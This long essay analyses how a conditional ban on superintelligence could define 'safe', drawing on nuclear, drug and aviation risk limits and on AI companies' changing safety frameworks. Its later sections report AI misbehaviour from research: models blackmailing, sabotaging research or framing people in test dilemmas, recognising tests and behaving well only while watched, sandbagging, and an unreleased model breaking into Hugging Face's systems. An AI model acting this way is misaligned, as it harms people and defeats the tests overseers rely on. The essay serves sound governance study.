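The 1986 policy contains two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC has described the policy statement as "not a regulation". The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* says that the NRC's new licensing rules of 2026, also known as Part 53, still do not codify the two objectives, and criticizes the rules for having no clear definition of "safe enough". The rules do contain some binding numbers, such as a radiation dose limit of 25 rem at the site boundary over two hours in certain accidents. For other events, applicants must use risk metrics "acceptable to the NRC", according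 to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

The benchmark of one in 10,000 applies to each reactor separately. If 400 reactors only just met it, there would be a core melt every 25 years on average. The same arithmetic would apply to a limit on superintelligence. If a treaty allowed each system a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and countries built 100 of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%, assuming the risks were independent.

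### Benefits, predecessors and standards

Drug regulators accept much larger risks. American law requires a manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective, and the FDA generally treats a drug as safe when the expected benefit justifies the risk. Chemotherapy that damages healthy cells can therefore count as safe for a patient with leukaemia but not for one with a headache. Tegmark wants a similar rule for AI. In the debate he defined the standard as "safe enough, the benefits outweigh the harms", with independent experts judging whether it is met.

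A patient who takes a dangerous drug stands to gain from it. Similarly, the National Academies note that regulators presume workers will accept higher risks than people who get little or nothing in return. A superintelligence could endanger people who had no share in its benefits and never agreed to the risk, so they might not be satisfied even if its total benefits exceeded its total harms.

Weighing harms also requires deciding which ones count. The preamble to the FLI's statement mentions economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties as well as extinction. Ball expects that any AI regulator in a democracy would be pressed to count job losses as a harm, and that threatened industries would use that rule to block useful technology. A system could then fail a safety test because it worked well enough to replace people.

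Comparing a technology with an existing one avoids some of this weighing. Under the NRC's 1986 policy, the risks to society from nuclear plants should be "comparable to or less than" those of viable competing ways of generating electricity. In 1980 the commission's advisers had estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant with the same output. A nuclear plant at that ceiling would compare well with most coal plants but badly with any cleaner competitor.

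AI companies make a similar comparison when they measure "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, notes that companies use different baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that sets its thresholds by what its AI would "uniquely" enable, so a capability that other models already offer might not count. If the baseline includes competitors' latest models, the standard can also drift. Ten successive releases that each add 10% to the existing risk will multiply it by 2.6, even though each increase looks small.

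Finally, "safe" can mean that a system meets a technical standard. Ball argued that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for evidence about an aircraft's parts, such as whether the material in a turbine blade meets a specification, rather than proof that the aircraft won't crash. Tegmark replied that regulators also want to know how often the whole aircraft will fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites aviation guidance that sets such a limit, allowing no more than one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours.

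The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its rules is adequately safe, but it can demand more if it learns of an unforeseen hazard. Its advisers wanted to judge the rules by whether the plants built under them met the safety goals. Without a similar outside check, a regulator could make any AI system count as "safe" by editing the list of tests.

### What "controllably" adds

The word "controllably" in the Future of Life Institute's statement arguably adds a requirement beyond safety. An uncontrolled system that was likely to hurt people would already be unsafe, but one that looked after everyone well while ignoring all instructions to stop would arguably be safe. A perfectly obedient system would be controllable, but arguably unsafe if it took its instructions from a dictator.

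Tegmark treats control as a separate standard. He would require the developer of a very powerful system to show that it could keep the system under control, as well as showing, for example, that the system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons. He also worries that humans could lose any say over what happens on the planet, which would be bad even if the machines were kind.

Control also has a more practical use, because estimates of risk can be wrong. The NRC's advisers wanted a low chance of a core melt, but they also wanted fewer than one in ten core melts to cause a large release of radiation. Requiring that superintelligence be developed "controllably" could serve the same purpose as a reactor's containment building, which is to keep a mistake from becoming a catastrophe. That works only if the operators keep control when the system misbehaves, which is a much stronger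 requirement than having an off switch.

### How much evidence is enough

Two people can agree on what "safe" means and still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to use the word. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that science alone cannot settle this. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a sensible person would demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

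Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they could report a probability and leave the decision to others. This would suit a conditional ban, since researchers could estimate the chance of catastrophe and legislators could set the limit. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one, and so has decided to stop checking.

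Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that these decisions arise as early as the classification of evidence. One of her examples came from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Classing borderline slides as cancerous leads to fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. An AI evaluator has a similar choice when a model's false answer could be either deception or confusion.

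In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows scientists to demand more evidence when an error would be terrible, but not to treat their dislike of a conclusion as evidence against it. By this standard, a researcher may require unusually strong evidence before calling a superintelligence safe, but may not discount good evidence because it might end the ban.

### A threshold for catastrophe

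The stakes can be turned into a limit on risk. Let *B* be the benefit if superintelligence goes well, *L* the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and *p* the probability of catastrophe. Suppose for now that refusing permission means never building it, and count that outcome as zero. Building it is better on average if

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > 0, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the limit is one in 1,000, or 0.1%.

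Most supporters of a conditional ban expect to get the benefit eventually, so refusing permission costs them less than *B*. Let *d* be the share of the benefit that a delay would destroy. If the delay also removed all the risk, waiting would be worth (1 − *d*)*B*, and building now would be better only if

*p* < *dB* / (*B* + *L*).

A delay that costs a tenth of the benefit therefore cuts the limit to a tenth of its former value.

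| Loss compared with benefit | Limit if refusal is final | Limit if a risk-free wait costs 10% of the benefit | Limit if it costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 9 times | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 999,999 times | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

Waiting may leave some risk, *q*, in which case the relevant quantity is roughly the reduction, *p* − *q*. If waiting would not lower the risk at all, even a small loss from delay would favor building now. In the third row, with a 10% loss from delay, building now makes sense only if waiting would lower the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points.

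The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different limit with the same kind of calculation. He counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence ends ageing. Launching it would risk those 40 years for a chance at another 1,360, so it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

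That figure assumes the alternative is never to launch. On the same assumptions, about 2.5% of people would die during a one-year wait, an average loss of about 34 years of expected life per person. If the wait removed the risk, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk was above about 2.4%. In Bostrom's models of timing, the best delay is usually less than ten years when the initial risk is substantial, and longer when safety improves slowly from a very dangerous start. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

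The timing of a pause matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge that loses value as AI advances. If the knowledge keeps half its value after each unit of progress, it keeps only an eighth after three, so research done too early may not help much. Stronger models could also make the research more productive, but waiting for them means accepting the risks of developing them.

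Much of the gap between 97% and 0.1% comes from differences over whose losses count. Bostrom leaves out future generations, and notes that counting them can justify very long delays if the delays reduce the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Someone who includes billions of possible future lives in *L* will get a far lower limit from the same estimate of the danger.

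If the loss of humanity is infinite, as some people would say, the limit falls to zero and "safe" has the Delaney meaning again. But the calculation also stops being useful, because a 50% chance of an infinite loss and a one-in-a-trillion chance have the same expected loss. Refusing to build superintelligence doesn't solve this, since humanity would still face some risk of extinction from other causes, and the expected loss from those is infinite too. A workable way to give survival absolute priority is to choose whichever course has the lower total chance of extinction. That could permit a superintelligence that carried a small risk of extinction but removed a larger one.

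### Limits proposed for AI

Few AI companies use a limit of this kind. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons because they name a danger but give no number that anyone could enforce consistently. UK nuclear regulators, by contrast, treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

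*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives thresholds from national self-interest. In its model, a pause becomes a country's best choice once the risk of catastrophe is high enough, and that level depends partly on the gap between the country's capabilities and its rival's. The paper uses 15% as its estimate of the actual risk, which is separate from how much risk anyone should accept. A rival also changes the simple formula above, because a country that holds back does not avoid all of *L* if the rival would build an equally dangerous system anyway.

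Stuart Russell has proposed the most explicit limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he says that if one in 10 million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His meltdown figure is 1,000 times stricter than the one Tegmark cited for the same industry. He also says that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. The article reports that AI executives put the chance of catastrophic harm at between 10% and 25%. If they referred to extinction alone, those estimates would be at least 10 million times his limit. NDTV reported that in 2026 he urged governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", which would at least stop one number from having to cover both job losses and extinction.

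It is doubtful that anyone could demonstrate a risk as low as one in 100 million, but a limit is not rigged just because it is strict. The formula gives this limit if extinction is about a million times as bad as the benefit is good and waiting until the risk was gone would lose 1% of that benefit. Someone who finds the limit too strict can dispute either figure. Russell would be rigging the criterion only if he had picked the number because no developer could meet it.

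## Narrowing safety to tests that are easy to pass

Supporters of development can loosen a safety criterion by choosing which tests a system has to pass, without proposing any limit on risk.

A minister who wants to lift a ban and has to write the tests could leave out dangers that nobody can measure, prefer tests on which cleverer systems do better, and let developers train their systems on similar questions. The minister could also set the pass mark after seeing the results. If a requirement still prevented the ban from being lifted, the minister could accept completed procedures in place of good outcomes, or raise the threshold at which the requirement applies. Most of these choices have a respectable justification, and AI companies have made several of them in their own safety policies.

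### Leaving out what nobody can measure

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards before the company develops or releases it. A danger gets the closest attention only if it is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "measurable", which means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track it. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

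OpenAI's framework puts several dangers that worry supporters of a ban on a second list, of "research categories". They include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), undermining safeguards, and replicating while resisting shutdown. The framework still addresses these dangers, for instance by calling for tests that overcome sandbagging or for a cautious estimate of the model's real abilities. But if a criterion for lifting the ban copied only the main list, a system could pass without anyone checking whether it had deceived its testers.

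OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves it to the company's rules on model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The stated reason was that persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm, not that it couldn't be measured. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". The first version of the framework had set a critical threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which seems a reasonable worry about a superintelligence.

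The argument for listing only measurable dangers is that officials can enforce a test, but can only argue about dangers they can't test for. That is a good reason not to invent a score where none exists, but it doesn't justify treating an unmeasured danger as absent. A regulator could instead record it as unresolved.

### Tests that reward ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how far safety benchmarks simply reward general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score, a weighted combination of its results on 12 standard benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They set the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the combination along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. The researchers then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark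 and compared each ranking with the ranking by ability. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to reflect | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
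| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with general ability about as strongly as scores on two maths exams correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains in ability as progress on safety. A company could do this by training a larger model and advertising its better ETHICS score.

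Even the choice of scoring formula can change what a safety test measures. Ren and colleagues studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one common measure of calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation. A drafter who required "good calibration" but left the formula to a technical annex could therefore get either a separate test of calibration or a second test of accuracy.

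A benchmark that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, since users are better off if abler models repeat fewer falsehoods. But a high correlation is a serious defect in a criterion for lifting the ban, because any superintelligence would be at the top of the ability ranking. A safe one and an unsafe one would both know what people consider ethical, so both would pass ETHICS, and the test would tell a regulator almost nothing about which was which. The benchmarks on which abler models did worse are more interesting for a regulator, and a drafter who wanted an easy pass would leave them out. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good test, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a test unrelated to ability may also be unrelated to safety.

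These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how today's models would rank. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) later examined the broader question of validity, or whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced relevant language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example. So about three in five benchmarks had either a contested definition or none.

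Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, and only 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. Still, if a law required a regulator to use "recognised safety benchmarks", the regulator could interpret that phrase in many ways.

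Bean and colleagues want designers to define precisely what they are measuring, say what the definition excludes, and test its components separately. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two standard checks of validity to 56 benchmarks. The first is whether a test agrees with other tests of the same thing, and the second is whether it differs from tests of other things. The comparison with general ability in *Safetywashing* was a check of the second kind, and a legislature could require one for every test in a criterion for lifting the ban.

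### Training on cases like the test

A good test can stop working if developers train on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, demonstrated this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell to 15%, or to about 3% when the transcripts also included good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% when the researchers nearly tripled the data.

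The training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used the same kind of training for a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training cases.

A regulator who required a misbehaviour rate below 5% would have failed the model before the most effective training and passed it afterwards. With the same questions and pass mark, an unsafe model would have become much more likely to pass. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

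Their best result came from quite different training data, namely conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This training produced the same improvement on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on the audits. A better score after training can therefore reflect a real improvement. To find out whether it does, the regulator would need to know what the training data contained and use tests that differ from it.

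Keeping the questions secret may not be enough, because a model that recognises a test could behave well until it is over.

### Pass marks, procedures and thresholds

If a regulator sets the pass mark just below a score it has already seen, the system passes no matter what it scored. Safe and unsafe systems would both pass, so the test could not distinguish between them. There seems to be no documented case of an AI company doing this to its own safety tests, but at least one has dropped the advance commitments that would make the practice easy to detect.

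Since September 2023, Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it handles catastrophic risks. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead asked its staff for a reasoned case that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The same version sets no pass mark for red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, because the right mark depends on the other defences. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders can no longer compare a result with a mark the company set beforehand.

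Judging safety by whether procedures were followed has a clearer precedent. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Lapses from 2024 that Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page show the difference. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. The delay was an obvious breach but had little bearing on safety. The missing techniques could have hidden a dangerous ability, although Anthropic thought the risk of that was low. It dealt with the delay partly by doubling the interval between evaluations to six months.

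Anthropic doesn't offer the procedural review as proof that its models are safe, and it has a separate process for outside experts to criticise its risk assessments. If a law ended a ban as soon as a developer had "completed an approved safety process", it would wrongly treat a completed procedure as proof of safety.

The closest example of a company moving a threshold when its models reached it concerns AI that does AI research. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A model that crossed it needed stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more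 subjective than we would like". The company replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a much higher threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. In July the company added that the threshold does not apply if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is constant or slowing for other reasons. It explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well continue.

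Anthropic has a good defense, although the change looks suspicious. The new threshold resembles a second, higher one that the old policy already had, for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Crossing the lower threshold would also have meant little extra work for the company, which had introduced the required security standard for relevant models in May 2025 and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

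The new definition may matter more later, because other duties depend on it. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold, and a risk report automatically requires outside review only if it covers such a model and its public version omits important information. METR's estimate of a doubling on well-specified tasks suggests how much could depend on the wording, because the threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities" and the company would have to decide how well those tasks represent overall capabilities.

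### Companies rewriting their own promises

Three other changes affect how much safety the companies promise.

| Change | Earlier position | Later position | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release nothing above "medium risk" | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Competitors can change the overall level of risk |
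| Anthropic, May 2025 | Its security standard excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all "sophisticated insiders" and all "state-compromised insiders" | Users getting round safeguards are a likelier danger than theft by staff |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Train or deploy potentially catastrophic models only with measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels" | It "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the whole industry "unilaterally" | If one company paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace |

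OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause about rivals. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still singled out the clause. It makes the acceptable danger of OpenAI's models depend partly on how dangerous a rival's models are. If the rival has almost no safeguards, weak ones at OpenAI could still count as "more protective". The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed assessment, argues more generally that the framework isn't "much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

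OpenAI did apply its highest threshold when that was inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, so whether this was a halt depends on when the safeguards counted as specified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level, and the company released it two days later.

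Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by then OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The timing would look bad if OpenAI raised the threshold. But the measures it announced in August went beyond the old framework, and making them compulsory would set a stricter standard.

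Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 was more drastic. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for it. Tests had put its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where they had too much knowledge of biology for the company to argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high. Governments had been slow to act. A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

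Anthropic is also unusually direct about narrowing in the announcement. It writes that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels so that they were easy to comply with. It chose instead to weaken the promise openly, saying that the easy definition would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI on balance prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It welcomes the new public risk reports, but points out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

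Anthropic still firmly promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. But if a careless rival is close behind, it promises only to consider a pause, and a race could easily produce that situation.

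Of the four signs of strategic use, timing counts most heavily against Anthropic. It narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first put the standard into effect, in an amendment it describes on its policy page as a "minor revision". After the amendment, the standard no longer had to stop "sophisticated" insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic defines these insiders as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or who can request temporary access, which makes them the people best placed to steal it.

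Anthropic has relaxed several commitments, but it also added to its list of dangerous capabilities in 2024 and 2025 and began publishing regular risk reports in 2026. The evidence of unequal rigour is also mixed. Version 2.2 required the company to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show otherwise, and Anthropic says it introduced safeguards in ambiguous cases. With Opus 4.6, however, it relied on a judgement that it admitted was subjective.

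Anthropic seems fairly likely to accept its main argument for the rewrite even if it led to the opposite result. If only the total risk from all developers matters, a company with a clear lead should be stricter, because its own restraint would then make a difference. Anthropic has promised to be stricter in that situation. It is harder to say whether it would have extended the security standard to more employees if its threat analysis had pointed the other way.

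On the whole, the record looks more like that of a company that found its promises too hard to keep, and mostly said so, than of one that secretly made the word "safe" meaningless. For a conditional ban, the company's motive matters less than who controls the text of its policy. If a law lifted the ban for developers that complied with their own published safety policies, every one of these amendments would have changed the condition for lifting it without a vote in any legislature.

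### When narrow tests add up to safety

One argument for narrow tests is that they work elsewhere. Aviation regulators check measurable properties of an aircraft, as Ball argued, and nobody has to settle the meaning of "safe" before each flight. Inspectors also cannot apply a broad, undefined standard consistently. Two honest inspectors who had to decide only whether a system was "safe" could reach opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule.

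Anthropic has run into this problem. Its earlier policies listed specific safeguards, while its recent ones call for "a strong argument" that a developer has controlled the risk. A developer can't meet that standard just by completing a checklist. But the company concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments. Replacing narrow tests with a broad standard makes the choice of judge more important.

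Narrow tests can show that a system is safe if together they cover nearly all the ways it could cause a catastrophe. Suppose tests show that each of ten known dangers has at most a 0.01% chance of causing one, so the total is at most 0.1%. If an eleventh, untested danger has a 5% chance, the total could be 5.1%, and more work on the first ten could not bring it below 5%. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy addressed this problem by requiring a "compelling case" that no untested threat posed a substantial risk.

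Regulators of superintelligence would lack the long experience of accidents that aviation regulators use to decide what belongs on the list. Many supporters of a ban also think the first accident could be too severe to recover from.

The tests also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved largely because nearly all of the relevant safety training was ordinary conversation. That had been enough for chatbots, but it did not carry over when the model could use tools and act on its own. Even a full set of conversational tests could have missed the problem. Aviation deals with this partly by limiting how often the whole aircraft may fail, as well as testing its parts.

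Finally, the tests must not all fail for the same reason. Suppose an unsafe system has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, and a safe one has a 99% chance. An unsafe system will pass all ten about once in a thousand times. If a system was 50% likely to be safe before testing, passing all ten raises that probability to 99.9%.

Now suppose that a fifth of unsafe systems recognise every test and behave well until it is over. Those systems will pass all ten, so the same results raise the probability of safety only to 82%. Adding another ninety tests of the same kind would make matters worse, because the systems that recognise tests would pass those too, while more safe systems would fail one by bad luck.

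A list of narrow tests may well be enough for something like a turbine blade, which can't detect or manipulate testing and has a limited job with familiar ways of going wrong. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep showing its models won't commit sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A superintelligence would probably be better at recognising tests than its examiners were at disguising them, so its regulator would also need evidence that didn't depend on how it chose to behave.

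## Burdens of proof that no evidence could meet

Opponents of development can also rig the criterion for lifting a ban by demanding evidence that no developer could produce. A burden of proof determines who must produce evidence, how strong it must be, and who loses if it is missing. The burden is unmeetable if no obtainable evidence could satisfy it, even for a safe system. The developer then always loses, so a ban that looks conditional is permanent.

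People can unintentionally set a burden of proof that no evidence could meet, because the demands sound like ordinary caution. It seems reasonable to want proof that a system will never cause a catastrophe, or to forbid dangerous experiments until somebody has shown they are safe.

### Proof that something will never happen

Ball objected to this kind of demand in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate. He said regulators don't generally require anyone to "prove a negative". The aircraft part standards he cited require affirmative statements, and he couldn't see what the equivalent would be for an AI system that can do almost anything.

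Tegmark answered that the company should calculate how likely each serious harm was, and that if it couldn't make its case it would be told to "come back when you can". He would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government.

Engineers routinely establish negative claims, such as "This bridge will not collapse under a 40-tonne lorry". But nobody can establish that a risk is zero, and Ball seems to agree. Asked for the probability that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people, he said about 0.01%, and added that an honest person "can't say zero". According to The Cognitive Revolution, he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot. Even this optimistic guess exceeds Stuart Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million a year, since 0.01% spread over a century is one in a million a year.

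Ball's and Tegmark's positions are closer than they sound. Ball said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, the results wouldn't concern him much, although he wouldn't support such a law. He is more worried about open-ended questions, because a panel that also had to consider job losses might block a useful model. A company facing the Supreme Court would still have to argue a negative, but it would only need evidence that its model was not likely to take over the world, and such evidence is possible to provide.

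Tegmark's answer depends on somebody knowing how to calculate the numbers. His main example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He puts the American toll at over 100,000 babies, but the drug harmed few children in the United States and more than 10,000 worldwide. The American number was low largely because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved the drug. This history supports his argument better than his own version does. But Kelsey was asking for studies that a drug company knew how to do. No AI company has an accepted way to calculate the chance that a superintelligence will overthrow a government, and until such a method exists, Tegmark's requirement would work as a ban.

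In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) asks for zero risk. He argues that researchers can hope at best for "Safer AI", never for "100% Safe AI", and that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". By that standard, a ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Yampolskiy is open about this, since he also argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. His standard would be misleading only if it were written into a law that was supposed to be temporary.

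### Evidence that the ban itself forbids

Ball also argued that a conditional ban is circular because it would prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that could end it. He said nobody can find out by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, so researchers "have to build at least big parts of it" and study them in a constrained setting.

Engineers often establish safety before they build, as one of Ball's critics pointed out in the exchange Mowshowitz reports. Bridge builders can do this because they have a theory that predicts how a structure will behave, and they add extra strength in case the theory is slightly wrong. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this works less well for software. Programs fail because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than too much of some measurable stress,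 so a designer can't simply make them stronger. Large AI models are probably even harder to predict.

Researchers could study smaller systems instead, but a short record of success proves little. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has worked *n* times out of *n*. For an observer who started with no opinion about how often it works, the probability that it will work next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe systems in a row would give 92%, and it would take 998 to reach 99.9%. The formula also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones. MIRI's treaty drafters have little reason to assume this, because they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability.

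Staged permission is a better reply to Ball. American law forbids companies from selling an unapproved drug but lets them test it on a few volunteers, then on more people if the first results are good. Tegmark mentions a similar arrangement for dangerous pathogens, which scientists may study only in special facilities with prior approval. A ban on superintelligence could allow a secure, licensed laboratory to build a system slightly more capable than those researchers already understand, and to build a more capable one only after they understood that system.

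Ball anticipated this arrangement and objected that if only a "specially sanctioned group" could do the research, it would have a monopoly and might become a "global governmental cartel". That could be a serious danger. But he is conceding that somebody could lawfully collect the evidence, so the burden would not be impossible to meet.

Testing in stages is itself risky, because an experiment with nearly superintelligent AI could harm everyone, not just volunteers as in a drug trial. If each of ten stages carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the whole programme would carry a chance of about 1%. Researchers might also misjudge a step and build a superintelligence by accident. Whether the evidence is worth that risk depends on the same comparison of benefits and losses that sets the risk limit for the finished system. Anyone who thinks the evidence isn't worth the risk shouldn't make it a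 condition for lifting the ban. ControlAI's draft bill restricts some of the research that could show a superintelligence to be safe, but it avoids this inconsistency because it has no clause for lifting the ban.

### More trials than anyone could run

Suppose a regulator will accept a small risk but wants the developer to demonstrate it by testing. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, the regulator can reject with 95% confidence any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the one for which

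(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

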